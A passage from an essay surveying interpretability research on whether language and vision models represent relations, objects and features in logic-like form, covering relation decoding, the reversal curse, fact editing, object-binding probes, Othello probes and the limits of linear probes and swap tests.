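Even where the formula works, it may not describe a relation between two things. By the middle of the network, GPT-J has already added facts about Davis, including his instrument, to the vector for his name, so the matrix may only read off what is there. Hernandez and colleagues gave GPT-J prompts that twice repeated a falsehood, such as that the capital of England is Oslo, and then asked for the capital. GPT-J's top answer was right 2% of the time, but applying the formula to the subject's vector gave the right answer 54% of the time. In logical terms, the vector for Davis might encode the one-place predicate PlaysTrumpet rather than the two-place relation Plays(davis, trumpet).

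*The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models* (Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues, 2025) provides good evidence for this by applying the matrix for one relation to the subjects of another. Matrices for the stereotypical gender of occupations, university degrees and character traits could be swapped in any combination with about 65% accuracy. The matrix for occupations even did better on character traits than their own matrix did. Christ and colleagues conclude that most of these matrices extract broad properties, such as gender or "country of", from whatever subject they are given.

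The matrices for the inside and outside colours of fruit were also interchangeable, though both were only about 30% accurate. A coconut is brown outside and white inside, so a matrix that represented either relation properly should give wrong answers for the other.

### How often a pair appears in training

Another explanation for the failures is that some pairs appear too rarely in the training data. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (Merullo, Smith and colleagues, 2025) counted how often the subject and object of a fact occur in the same stretch of text in the public training data of GPT-J and two OLMo models. The average count for a relation correlated strongly (0.82) with how often edits based on the linear formula worked. The correlation was weaker for counts of subjects or objects alone.

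Edits worked more than 90% of the time, on average, for relations whose pairs had occurred together in the training data about 1,000 times for OLMo 7B, 2,000 times for GPT-J and 4,000 times for the smaller OLMo 1B. Relations that passed this threshold early in training were already linear at that point. The relation between countries and their capitals, which often occur together, is linear, but the one between companies and their chief executives, which occur together much less often, isn't.

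The results for chief executives fit both explanations, because their names are rare and there are many of them. Stars and constellations distinguish the two explanations, because there are only 88 constellations but a star and its constellation rarely occurred together (about 21 times on average). OLMo 7B named the right constellation 84% of the time after seeing five examples, but edits through the linear formula worked only 44% of the time. This favours the frequency explanation, although Merullo and colleagues didn't train models on altered data to check that frequency is the cause. The result also doesn't show how OLMo stores the constellations it names correctly.

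In logic, a predicate applies to an obscure star exactly as it does to the Sun. A form that appears only after a thousand or more repetitions looks more like something the network builds from many separate associations, once it has enough of them for a shared map to be useful.

A relation can also be reflected in the vectors without any shared direction. In *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure*, Cowley, Lau and colleagues (2026) compared words for states of water with Celsius temperatures in Gemma 2 2B. Steps between states, such as from icy water to boiling water, were almost perpendicular to the corresponding steps between temperatures, such as from 1 °C to 100 °C, with an average cosine of 0.07. If "has the temperature" were a fixed offset, the steps would be parallel and the cosine would be 1. "Boiling water" and "100 °C" also shared none of their 20 most active sparse autoencoder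 features.

Cowley and colleagues then tested whether the steps between words resemble one another in the same pattern as the steps between the matching temperatures. For example, if the step from icy to boiling water resembles the step from cold to hot water, the step from 1 °C to 100 °C should also resemble the step from 8 °C to 55 °C. The two patterns had a rank correlation of 0.62, compared with an average of 0.31 when the researchers paired words and temperatures at random. They found similar matches for familiar metaphors, including argument as war.

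So a search for offsets or shared features can miss a relation that shapes how the vectors are arranged. But the researchers supplied the pairing of words with temperatures, and a correlation can't show that Gemma uses the arrangement to work out how hot boiling water is.

### Facts that work in one direction

The best-known evidence against the idea that models store facts as relations is the reversal curse, which Lukas Berglund and colleagues reported in 2023. They trained models on invented facts such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey through Time'". When asked who directed "A Journey through Time", the models often failed to produce her name. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) traces this to training that predicts each word from the words before it. Training on the sentence teaches the model to produce the film's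 title after the director's name, but not the reverse. Models are much more flexible with facts stated in the prompt, where both names are available as input.

*The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) ruled out the possibility that models fail to recall facts in reverse just because they haven't learned that the relation can be reversed. The models were shown most facts in both directions and a few in only one. In the largest dataset, only 200 of 20,000 facts appeared in a single direction. Models trained to predict the next word still got almost none of those 200 right in reverse.

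Models did better when they were trained to fill in words hidden anywhere in a sentence. On reversed questions about fictional celebrities, accuracy was 86% for BERT, an older model designed for such training, and 45% for a version of Gemma 3 trained in a similar way. When the researchers never hid the name that the reversed question asks for, accuracy fell to zero. The models apparently needed practice at producing the name from the rest of the fact.

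Even the successful models seemed to store each fact twice. The activation vectors for a fact and its reverse were far apart. A linear probe also had trouble distinguishing the vector difference between a fact and its reverse from the vector difference between that fact and certain others, so there was no consistent change to the vector that meant "reverse this". A more complicated link between the two is still possible. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) reports that a change to the training data lets even a one-layer transformer learn to reverse facts, so the failure is not inevitable with next-word training.

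Larger models do better, but they still have the problem. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. GPT-5 and Gemini 3, which newer models have since replaced, could reproduce 95–98% of the facts in their original context. The study counted a fact as recalled if a model could answer differently worded questions about it in both directions. Without reasoning first, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 failed to recall 25–33% of the facts. Models did worse on reversed questions than on direct ones, but no worse when they could choose from a list of answers. When models reasoned first, they recalled 40–65% of the facts that they had stored but couldn't recall directly.

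Calderon and colleagues take this to mean that models have the facts but can't always retrieve them. That seems right, but it doesn't show that the facts are stored in a form that can be used in both directions. In one of their examples, the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. A model that can't name the band when given the club may still pick Oasis from a list, because it can take each band in turn and check where it played its first gig. Reasoning lets a model do the same with candidates it generates itself. A model could therefore answer questions in both directions using associations that run in only one.

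### Changing a single fact

Editing a stored fact is a more direct test, because researchers can see what else changes. In 2022, Kevin Meng and colleagues developed causal tracing to find where a model stores a fact. They disturbed the vectors for the subject until the model stopped giving the right answer, then restored the original activations one at a time to see which brought the answer back. This pointed to the middle layers, at the last token of the subject's name. Their editing method, ROME, changes a weight matrix in one of these layers.

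ROME treats the matrix W as a memory. A vector k that stands for the subject goes in as a key, and a vector v that carries facts about the subject comes out. To make the model believe that the capital of France is Lyon, we need a new matrix that gives a different output v′ for the key "France" and otherwise changes as little as possible. In its simplest form this is

W′ = W + (v′ − Wk)kᵀ / (k·k)

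For any other key q, the output changes by (v′ − Wk)(k·q)/(k·k), which is zero if q is perpendicular to k. This keeps the edit from changing facts about Japan. But the question "Lyon is the capital of which country?" produces the key for Lyon, and if that key is also perpendicular to the one for France, the edit has no effect there either.

*Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes edits that change a model's answer to the original question but not to the reversed one. Its remedy is to write the fact into the model under keys from both sides of the statement, so that it can be retrieved from either side.

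Editing one fact often fails to update other facts that follow from it, too. In an example from *ChainEdit* (2025), a model is edited so that Alice's father is Carol, whose spouse is Mary, but it still names Rose as Alice's mother. To correct this, *ChainEdit* generates a second edit from the rule that a person's mother is their father's spouse. *Benchmarking Knowledge Editing using Logical Rules* (2026) tested ROME and ordinary fine-tuning on versions of GPT-2. Fine-tuned models scored very low on facts that followed from an edit. ROME also did badly, except with the two larger versions on one of the two tests.

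Some of these results are not clearly failures. Alice's parents need not be married to each other, so someone who learns that Carol is her father can reasonably still believe that Rose is her mother. The reversed question is a fairer test because its answer follows without any further assumptions.

### Whether small updates can respect logic

ROME is one method among many, so a better one might avoid these problems. Chang, Mucsányi and Oh (2026), in *Dynamics Reveals Structure*, examined whether any small change to a network's weights could be relied on to carry through to its logical consequences. They give each statement q a score, such as how strongly the model favours it, and a vector φ_q that records how much the score changes with each weight. For a small change Δθ to the weights,

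change in the score of q ≈ φ_q · Δθ

If "not q" should lose whatever q gains, for every possible Δθ, then the vector for "not q" must be −φ_q. Parent(a, b) and Child(b, a) must have the same vector, because they mean the same thing. Chang and colleagues also require that unrelated facts can be changed independently. From this and the negation requirement, they prove that the vectors must be sums of tensor products, each pairing a vector for the two entities with a vector for the relation. Negation reverses the sign of the relation's vector. Smolensky proposed tensor products as one way for a network to represent structure, but Chang and colleagues derive them from requirements on the updates.

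Combining facts with "and" causes a problem. A model needs to do this to get, for example, from "Ann was born in France" and "the capital of France is Paris" to the capital of the country where Ann was born. Suppose a function F takes the vectors for p and q and returns the vector for "p and q". Let u be the vector for p and −u the vector for "not p". Since "p and p" just means p, F(u, u) = u, and likewise F(−u, −u) = −u. Chang and colleagues also argue that F must be bilinear, so reversing the sign of one input reverses the sign of the output. Reversing both then changes nothing, so F(−u, −u) = F(u, u) = u. But u can equal −u only if it is zero, and in that case no small update can change how the model treats p.

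The weak point is the assumption that makes F bilinear. It requires that if the changes to some statements always cancel out, they still cancel out after we add "and q" to each statement. Ordinary probabilities violate this. Suppose a forecaster has probabilities for rain with wind, rain without wind, wind without rain, and neither. She raises the first by 0.1 and lowers the last by 0.1. Rain becomes 0.1 more likely and no rain 0.1 less likely, so these changes cancel out. But "rain and wind" becomes 0.1 more likely while "no rain and wind" stays the same. Those changes don't cancel out, and they shouldn't, because wind has become more likely.

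The forecaster's probabilities obey the rules for "not" and "and" after every such change, and each change is linear, so linear updates don't conflict with logic in general. But her method needs a number for every combination of facts, and 20 yes-or-no facts have about a million combinations. The theorem is better evidence that a network can't get the same result with far fewer numbers by computing the vector for an "and" statement from the vectors of its parts with a bilinear function. Chang and colleagues say that an editor could still succeed by choosing its updates carefully or by making larger ones.

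Current models don't meet even the requirement for negation. In two Qwen3 models and Olmo 3 7B, the vectors for a fact and its negation had a cosine of about 0.85 instead of the required −1. An update that makes the model favour a statement will therefore usually make it favour the negation too. The wording probably explains part of this similarity, since a statement and its negation can end in the same word, and the researchers measured only the last layer and the output weights, which strongly influence which word the model produces. But an edit to those weights would have the same problem.

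### Relations that behave like predicates

Small networks can learn relations that work in both directions. Kim, Kim and colleagues trained models from scratch on 1,000 invented families (*Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing*, 2025). For half of the families, they left out who was whose father or mother, though the other facts implied it. All the models memorised the training data, but those trained without a strong enough penalty on large weights failed on the missing facts. With a stronger penalty, some models got nearly all of the missing facts right, while others still failed.

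In the successful models, the researchers found that each relation r fitted a matrix M_r with

sᵀM_r o ≈ 1 if the relation holds between s and o, and 0 if it doesn't

Suppose Ann is the vector (1, 0), Bob is (0, 1), and the matrix for "husband" has rows (0, 1) and (0, 0). Multiplying Ann's vector by the matrix and then by Bob's vector gives 1, which means Ann's husband is Bob. Starting with Bob and ending with Ann gives 0. If we swap the matrix's rows and columns, starting with Bob and ending with Ann gives 1, which means Bob's wife is Ann. Swapping the rows and columns of the fitted matrix for "husband" also gave a matrix that picked out wives, and multiplying the fitted matrices for "mother" and "husband" gave one that picked out fathers.

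Kim and colleagues then edited the models to give a woman a new husband. The edit worked in both successful and unsuccessful models. In the successful ones, the new husband usually also gained a wife and children, but in the others he almost never did. The matrices' fit to a model explained 94% of the variation in how far its edits carried over to related facts. In these models, "husband" is close to a two-place predicate, in that it has an inverse and changing it changes related facts.

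Simple arithmetic relations, such as "plus 6", also have some of this generality. Christ and colleagues fitted a compact formula to three quarters of a set of such relations, and the formula produced matrices for the remaining quarter that were 96% accurate. On ordinary facts, the same approach worked only for new relations that were almost interchangeable with ones used in the fitting.

Most facts that large models learn from text seem to be stored differently. A model has one map that covers many countries and their capitals, but the map runs from country to capital and may just read off a property of the country. Facts about companies and their chief executives look more like a collection of separate associations, at least in the models tested so far. The family experiment shows that transformers aren't limited to storing facts in these ways, but its data were unusually tidy, and Kim and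 colleagues haven't checked whether large models trained on ordinary text ever learn relations in the same form as the model in that experiment.

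## Whether vision models divide an image into objects

Unlike a text, a photograph has no words that already divide the world into things. A vision model that represents objects must determine where one ends and the next begins, which Smith considered an achievement. A single car may cover dozens of image patches, and nothing in the input marks them as belonging together.

### Networks with built-in slots

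*On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks* (2020) calls the task of turning raw input into meaningful entities the segregation problem. It argues that objects vary too much for networks to learn about them from labelled examples alone. One response was to design networks with separate places to represent objects. In *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention* (2020), Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues gave a network a small set of vectors, called slots, that start with random values and compete for parts of the image over three rounds.

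In each round, the network scores how well every slot matches every location, then converts the scores at each location into shares that add up to 1 across the slots. If two slots score 2 and 0 at a location, the first gets a share of e²/(e² + 1), or about 88%, and the second gets 12%. The network then updates each slot using an average of the features at all locations, weighted by the slot's shares. In one version, a decoder is trained to redraw the image by drawing each slot separately and combining the results.

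On computer-generated scenes of simple solids, the slots' division of the image matched the true objects with a score of 98.8, where 100 is perfect. Any slot can hold any object, much as a logician can use the letter *a* for anything, and Locatello and colleagues compared slots to the object files of human vision. But somebody has to choose the number of slots. *Sensitivity of Slot-Based Object-Centric Models to their Number of Slots* (2023) describes how such models can split one object into several or merge several into one. According to the paper, whether a tree is one object or every branch and leaf is a separate one depends partly on the task.

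### A probe for pairs of patches

A network can represent objects when its designers build in slots for them. In *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025) tested ordinary vision transformers, which have no slots. Their probe, IsSameObject, takes the activation vectors of two patches and estimates the probability that both belong to the same object. They trained it on photographs in which people had outlined the objects.

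A linear probe can't reliably tell whether two image patches belong to the same object, because it gives each patch a number and adds the two numbers. Suppose a photograph shows a mug and a plate, and the probe gives mug patches *m* and plate patches *p*. Two mug patches score 2*m*, two plate patches score 2*p*, and one of each scores *m* + *p*, exactly halfway between. Any threshold that accepts both same-object pairs therefore also accepts the mixed pair.

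A quadratic probe multiplies the two vectors' numbers together:

score = xᵀWy + b

If mug patches have the value +1 along some direction and plate patches have −1, multiplying the values of two patches gives +1 when they belong to the same object and −1 when they don't. Attention heads multiply vectors in this way when they match queries with keys, so a transformer could use this information.

The best layer of each model gave these results:

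| Model | What it learned to do in training | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-Large | Match different views of an image | 90.2% |
| DINOv2-Giant | Same | 88.8% |
| DINOv2-Base | Same | 87.5% |
| DINOv2-Small | Same | 86.7% |
| Supervised ViT-L | Name the main object | 84.2% |
| CLIP ViT-L | Match images with captions | 82.9% |
| MAE ViT-L | Fill in hidden patches | 76.3% |

Most pairs of patches come from different objects, so always predicting "different" would be right 72.6% of the time. The probe on DINOv2-Large avoids almost two thirds of that baseline's errors, while the probe on MAE avoids about one in seven. The models have similar designs, so the ability seems to come from training. The quadratic probe also did better than one that predicted each patch's class and then compared the predictions, so the signal contains more than whether the two patches share a class.

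To see how the models encode this, Li and colleagues made a picture of four identical red cars. They subtracted the vectors for one car's patches from the vectors for the matching patches of the other three. The differences formed three separate clusters along only three directions, so the signal takes up a small part of the activation space, as binding tags do in language models. But the cars were also in different places, so the clusters could partly reflect location.

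Another picture showed two identical red cars, a red car of another make and a red boat. Early layers grouped patches by surface appearance, middle layers separated the individual vehicles, and later layers increasingly treated all the cars as the same. A vision model may therefore distinguish individual objects for only part of its computation.

The researchers then shuffled the binding part of the vectors among the patches of each image. A newly trained classifier was worse at outlining individual objects, and the overlap between its outlines and the true ones fell from 35% to 28%. When they instead gave every patch its object's average binding vector, the overlap rose to 37%. Shuffling also increased the error on DINOv2's own training task. However, Li and colleagues say they did not establish a causal link between object binding and performance on later tasks. They had to assume that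 the probe cleanly separates binding from other features, and a shuffle that also scrambled information about location or class could have similar effects.

### How far the signal reaches

Two patches picked at random from one object are usually close together, so a probe can score well by linking neighbours. Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, measured how the probe's answer changes with distance when both patches belong to the same object. In DINOv3, a newer model, the probability of "same object" for the largest objects fell from 0.74 for patches less than three apart to 0.50 for patches at least 22 apart. Smaller objects gave nearly the same curve over the distances that fit inside them. The curve fits the formula

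P(same | d) = a·e^(−d/λ) + c

where *d* is the distance in patches, λ sets how quickly the signal fades, and *c* is the floor it fades to. On a second set of photographs, λ was about 5.5 and *c* about 0.43, so the part that fades shrinks to 37% of its size every five or six patches. CLIP showed the same pattern. MAE had almost no signal to begin with.

The fading makes it hard to recognise that patches of a large object belong together. The probe recognised 97.5% of same-object pairs in objects of two to four patches, but only 61.6% in objects of 64 or more. It was also 12 to 13 percentage points worse at separating two objects of the same class, such as two chairs, than two objects of different classes. This gap hardly changed when Singal compared only pairs at similar distances or objects of similar size. A simple measure of vector similarity produced a gap about half as large.

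The probe linked a part to its whole, such as a handle to its mug, as readily as it linked two patches within the whole. This is hardly a mistake, since a handle is part of the mug. But a yes-or-no answer about two patches can't represent the handle and the mug as separate objects, as the logical statement PartOf(h, m) does, where *h* is the handle and *m* is the mug. Occlusion made no difference once object size was taken into account.

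Singal grants that some fading is expected because nearby patches tend to look alike. Distant patches also usually belong to different objects, so a probe with imperfect information should output a lower estimate for them. Singal puts more weight on the floor, which suggests that some binding survives at any distance and seems to track class. A floor of 0.43 is weak evidence of this by itself. The training data had equal numbers of same-object and different-object pairs, so a probe with no information should output about 0.5. The floor needs to be compared with the probe's outputs for different-object pairs at the same distance.

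### Objects or local coherence

If patches 1 and 2 belong to the same object, and so do patches 2 and 3, then patches 1 and 3 do as well. A signal that fades with distance breaks this rule, because it links neighbouring patches along a bus but doesn't link the front of the bus to the back. A network could fix this by following the chain of links, but in a row of similar, touching cars, the chain might continue from one car into the next.

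In *I Walk the Line*, Tartaglini and Lepori (2026) trained probes on pictures of two identical blobs, then rotated or rearranged the patches so that the outlines no longer joined up. The probes did better on the intact blobs, which suggests that continuous outlines are one of the local cues models use to group patches. They also found attention heads, mostly in the first four layers, that respond when an outline continues from one patch to the next. Switching off five of these heads often reduced the probes' accuracy more on intact blobs than on scrambled ones. But accuracy on the scrambled blobs was still far above the 50% expected from guessing, so the models also rely heavily on how close together patches are and how similar they look.

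In one of Li and colleagues' pictures, the probe distinguished overlapping deer and connected separate visible regions of the same deer, which is some evidence for more than local coherence. Singal's averages over thousands of photographs should be given more weight than this one picture.

Both sets of results make sense if the models mostly group patches that are close together and show the same kind of thing. Such patches usually belong to the same object, so this is a useful way to find objects. But it doesn't represent which individual object a patch belongs to, and we expect it to fail when similar objects are crowded together.

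### Colours and shapes in crowded scenes

Vision-language models have trouble with scenes that contain many objects with shared features. In *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models*, Campbell, Rane and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4o and three other models to find a target among up to 50 other shapes. All four always found a green circle among red circles. When the target was a green L among red Ls and green Ts, accuracy was about 90% with five objects and dropped substantially as the number grew. The models also made more errors when describing scenes where objects shared features. For example, when shown a green X, a green triangle and a yellow triangle, a model could report a yellow X. People make the same kind of mistake, called an illusory conjunction, when they have to answer quickly.

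These errors are evidence against models having a separate pattern for every coloured shape, since a model with only such patterns would have no separate representation of yellow to assign to the wrong object. *Binding Visual Features Point by Point* (Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues, 2026) tested this in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL. The model's vectors for coloured letters fitted a scheme with shared patterns for colours and shapes (correlation 0.93) better than one with a separate pattern for each combination (0.63). When the model searched for a target, it attended mainly to objects with the target's colour or shape.

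Qwen2-VL uses location to track which features belong to the same object. In *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025) showed the model four coloured shapes and asked for the colour of one. When they swapped the parts of the model's internal vectors that mark two shapes' positions, the model gave the other shape's colour 93–99% of the time. These position markers were weaker when objects shared features. On grids of 16 objects, the model described a missing object correctly 79% of the time if the objects had distinct features, but only 59% if they shared features. Copying in position information from images whose objects had distinct features raised the 59% to 70%.

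A position marker links green to square, which is part of what the letter *a* does. But it marks a place, as in Strawson's "there is snow there", and these experiments don't show that it would stay with the square if the square moved.

Models make fewer binding errors when they process objects one at a time. Haputhanthri and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL on images of up to ten objects, either to state the number immediately or to give each object's coordinates first. With 11 to 15 objects, accuracy fell to 0% for the version that answered immediately, while the version that gave coordinates first still counted well. Another model, Molmo, seems to track which objects it has counted. When the researchers redirected its attention to an earlier object, it continued with the objects it hadn't yet counted.

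### Counting in 2026

Counting is a demanding test because a model has to find every object exactly once. *Visual Structures Helps Visual Reasoning* (2025) reports that GPT-4o counted 10 to 20 objects in simple drawings correctly only 12% of the time. The best newer models do far better. *Give the Model a Finger* (Jia, Geng and colleagues, 2026) measured the largest number of dots that each of nine models could count exactly at least 80% of the time. It was 3 for Grok 4.20, 20 for Claude Sonnet 5, and 150 for Gemini 3.7 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

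Most of the dots were identical black discs, so the two Gemini models can treat things as distinct when they differ only in location. They may not represent all 150 objects at once, because they may reason step by step before answering. Photographs are still difficult, with a best score of 92% for 2 to 10 objects but only 52% for 8 to 80. When the models marked each object as they counted, the better ones missed objects much more often than they counted one twice.

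A model that gives the wrong count may still represent the right one. *The Count Is There, but Misaligned* (El-Shangiti, Nurgazy and colleagues, 2026) found that when four small models answered wrongly, probes could often still read the correct count, from one to nine. But a network could represent "five" as a feature of the whole image without representing five separate things.

In other tests, how close parts are to each other doesn't reliably show which ones belong together. In *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), none of six leading models solved any of the five problems that involved counting tangled loops, while people solved all of them. GPT-5.5 had the highest overall score of the models, 10.6%, compared with 96.1% for people. Newer models can separate similar things at least some of the time. *MarrBench* (2026) reports that Gemini 4 Argon, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 each traced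 all 11 separate glands in an image, while Qwen3.8 drew 12 straight strips.

### Which marks of an object are present

Vision models clearly group patches into objects, at least when the objects are small, and they tie colours to shapes. The best can also count identical objects. The evidence is more mixed on whether they represent properties in a general way, so that "dirty" is the same property in a kitchen as on a carpet. Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2026), in *Do vision models know that three is three?*, searched 46 vision models for directions that represent changes such as clean to dirty. Within one kind of image, such as kitchens, they almost always found one. The directions for two different kinds of image matched better than chance in 82% of cases for ancient to modern, 52% for clean to dirty and 18% for dry to wet. Directions tended to match more in models trained on images with captions,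 perhaps because captions use the same word for a property in different kinds of image.

Identity is harder for current models. A model that represents objects should be able to work out that two appearances are the same cat, or c = d in logical notation. *PhysCount* (Lu, Lv and colleagues, 2026) tests this with photographs containing mirrors and glass, in which five visible cats may be only four animals because one is also reflected. The questions came in sets of about seven, each set about one photograph. Gemini 3.7 Flash answered every question correctly in only 13% of sets and GPT-6 Astra in 3%, while people averaged 96%.

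The counting errors only partly support Lu and colleagues' conclusion that matching appearances to things is the main difficulty. Gemini was off by an average of 2.7 when it counted appearances and 2.0 when it counted physical things, so it made errors even when it didn't have to match appearances to things. However, its error relative to the correct answer did rise, from 20% for appearances to 27% for physical things, because the correct answers are smaller for physical things.

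There is least evidence on whether a vision model's representation of an object stays with it as it moves and changes. The experiments on activations used still images, so they couldn't show whether a representation was tied to an object or to its location. A video in which two identical balls swap places would distinguish these possibilities. If the model's markers work like names, each should follow its ball, and editing the activations before the swap so that the model represents one ball as red should leave it representing that same ball as red afterwards.

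## Whether the decomposition is in the network or in the analyst's choices

To run the test with two balls, researchers would first have to decide that the balls are the objects and that colour is one of their properties. Every experiment so far began with a decision like this. Researchers chose the 60 names that the probes on Tulu could recognise, the roles to test with DISCOVER, and the outlines that marked where each object ends for IsSameObject. A good result may therefore depend as much on these choices as on the network.

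*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) gives three conditions for saying that something inside a system represents a property. It must carry information about the property, the system must use that information, and misrepresentation must be possible. Suppose an activation normally occurs when two faces have the same expression. If it occurs when the expressions differ, and the network then gives the wrong answer, the activation has misrepresented the faces. Probes and interventions can test the first two conditions, but only for a property the researcher already has in mind.

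### Black and white, or mine and yours

The Othello network shows how much the choice of property matters. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) used probes to classify each square as black, white or empty from the network's activations. Linear probes did badly and non-linear ones did well, so the network seemed to encode the board in a complicated way.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, changed the predicates instead of the probe. They asked whether a stone belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"):

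| Probe | First layer | Best layer |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, black/white/empty | 62.2% | 75.0% |
| Non-linear, black/white/empty | 63.4% | 98.7% |
| Linear, mine/yours/empty | 90.9% | 99.6% |

Always guessing a square's most common state at that point in the game is right 61.8% of the time, so the linear probes for black and white started out barely better than this baseline. Even a probe that only recognises empty squares and guesses the colour of every stone should be right about 75% of the time, because about half the squares are empty in an average position.

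A non-linear probe can recover whether a stone is black or white from a network that encodes only whether the stone is mine or yours and whose turn it is, but a linear probe can't. Let *m* be 1 if the stone is mine and −1 if it is yours, and let *t* be 1 if Black is about to move and −1 if White is. The stone is black exactly when *m* × *t* = 1, and a linear probe can add *m* and *t* but can't multiply them.

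*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) points out that the network's encoding is sensible because the rules for a legal move depend only on which stones are the current player's and which are the opponent's. Nanda and colleagues also found some attention heads that attend only to the current player's moves and others that attend only to the opponent's.

So the network did represent the board, and the first researchers had tried the wrong predicates. A failed probe shows only that one kind of probe can't find one predicate in one place. We should therefore be careful about what we conclude from the poor scores for whether one block is on another, or from the failure to recover the contents of seven boxes from a single vector. In both cases the researchers probed for predicates a person would use, but the Othello network also represents some things a person might not think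 to look for, such as which stones the last move turned over.

### Claims about linearity that can fail

This excuse is dangerous because someone who believes that networks represent objects could use it to explain away any negative result. Lee and colleagues find the same problem in the weak version of the linear representation hypothesis, which says that some features are directions. Its defenders can dismiss each counterexample by saying that it isn't one of those features.

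Their remedy is to make claims about one feature at a time, and to fix four things before testing: the model, the place in the model, the definition of the feature and the dataset. The feature is then linearly represented if there are a matrix W and a vector b such that

average over inputs x of loss(W h(x) + b, y(x)) ≤ ε

Here h(x) is the activation vector, y(x) is the correct value of the feature, and ε is the error we tolerate. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, and ε is 0.01, the claim is true of mine/yours/empty in the later layers of the Othello network and false of black/white/empty in every layer. These results are consistent because they concern different features.

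What researchers find depends on the examples, layer and model they choose. One study of gender in language models looks at pairs like "king" and "queen", and another looks at stereotypes in sentences about nurses, so a result from one need not hold for the other. The theoretical arguments that networks should represent concepts as directions cover only the last layer, but experiments usually find the clearest directions in the middle layers. Results for one model may also not hold for its successor.

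Whether a code counts as linear can even depend on how the analyst defines the feature. Nanda and colleagues imagine a network that calculates the gravity between two bodies and has a neuron whose value is the square of the distance between them. The neuron represents distance non-linearly, but it linearly represents squared distance, which is the quantity in Newton's law.

The claim that networks represent objects is at least as vague as the claim that some features are directions. A testable version would specify the model, the layer, what counts as the marker of an object, and the texts or pictures used. The experiments on binding mostly specify these things, but as a result they address a much narrower question.

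### Reading directions and writing directions

Positive results need as much care as negative ones, because a probe can find information that the network doesn't use. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine adding one neuron to a copy of a language model. The neuron records the gender of a sentence's subject but has no outgoing connections, so the copy behaves exactly like the original. A probe could still read gender perfectly from this neuron.

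Even if the network does use a feature, the direction that a probe finds may be the wrong one to edit. A feature has a writing direction, which the network adds to its activations when the feature is present, and a reading direction, which recovers the feature's strength. Researchers often assume that these are the same. Garg and colleagues prove that they can be nearly at right angles while every reading stays accurate. Take two features, cat and happy:

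| Feature | Writing direction | Reading direction |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | (1, 0, 3, 0) | (1, 0, 0, 3) |
| Happy | (0, 1, 3, 0) | (0, 1, 0, 3) |

A text about a cat has the activation vector (1, 0, 3, 0), which gives a reading of 1 for cat and 0 for happy. A text about a happy cat has the vector (1, 1, 6, 0), which gives a reading of 1 for both. All four readings are correct, but the angle between cat's writing and reading directions is 84 degrees. The writing directions for cat and happy are only about 26 degrees apart, although the two features are unrelated.

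Suppose a researcher uses a probe to find the reading direction for cat, then adds that direction to the activations to get more text about cats. The reading for cat rises by 10, but the reading for happy also rises by 9. Adding the writing direction instead would have raised the cat reading by 1 and left the happy reading unchanged.

This arrangement needs long vectors, which have length 3.2 in the example. Garg and colleagues prove that if all the vectors have length close to 1, features can be read accurately only if the two directions for each one nearly coincide. They don't claim that trained networks are as extreme as the example. But the result clears up a confusion about sparse autoencoders, which have one set of weights for reading a feature and another for writing it. Researchers have wondered which set gives the feature's true direction, when there may be no single true direction.

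### Mappings that fit any network

To show that a network follows a particular algorithm, some researchers look for a mapping from the network's activations to the algorithm's variables, such as "the first two shapes are the same". To test the mapping, they run the network on two inputs and copy the part of the activations that stands for one variable from the second run into the first. If the network follows the algorithm, its output should match what the algorithm gives after the same change.

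Long before the swap test, the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that almost any physical system carries out almost any computation if we allow almost any mapping between its physical states and the steps of the computation. The swap test seems to avoid this problem because the network also has to behave correctly after an edit.

The swap test still depends on the analyst's choices if the mapping between the network's activations and the algorithm's variables is flexible enough. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that if the mapping can be any reversible function, a network that solves a task passes the swap test for any algorithm that solves the same task. The proof also requires some fairly mild conditions: the possible inputs are countable, no layer loses information about the input, every output is reachable from every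 layer, and the network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order. Because the activations still identify the whole input, the mapping can treat each input as a special case and send every swapped state to activations that produce the right output.

The researchers also trained such mappings. In one task, Juana and Kristi find a mango, Kristi gives it to someone, and the model has to continue with "Juana". The algorithm has one variable, the order of the names. With a flexible mapping, language models with random weights passed 100% of the swap tests, although they couldn't do the task at all. Linear mappings were nearly perfect only in the fully trained model, and their success rose roughly in step with the model's success at the task.

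This makes it tempting to allow only linear mappings, but they can also invent a variable. In *Parasite Features*, the researchers made up a rule on which men take singular verbs and women take plural ones, so that "the man" goes with "is" and "the woman" with "are". No competent model of English follows it. But suppose one number in the activations records gender, −2 for a man and 2 for a woman, and a second number makes the verb plural if it is above zero. Both subjects are singular, so their vectors might be

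man: (−2, −1)

woman: (2, −1)

Swapping only the first number changes the gender but not the verb. A linear mapping can instead treat the diagonal direction (1, 1) as the variable. Copying the woman's position along the diagonal into the man's vector adds (2, 2), which gives (0, 1), and the verb becomes plural. The swap test succeeds because the mapping combines a direction that separates men from women with an unrelated direction that controls verbs. The researchers found a mapping like this in the language model Pythia-1b. Simple rotations of the activations worked less well, but one extra linear step on two dimensions was enough.

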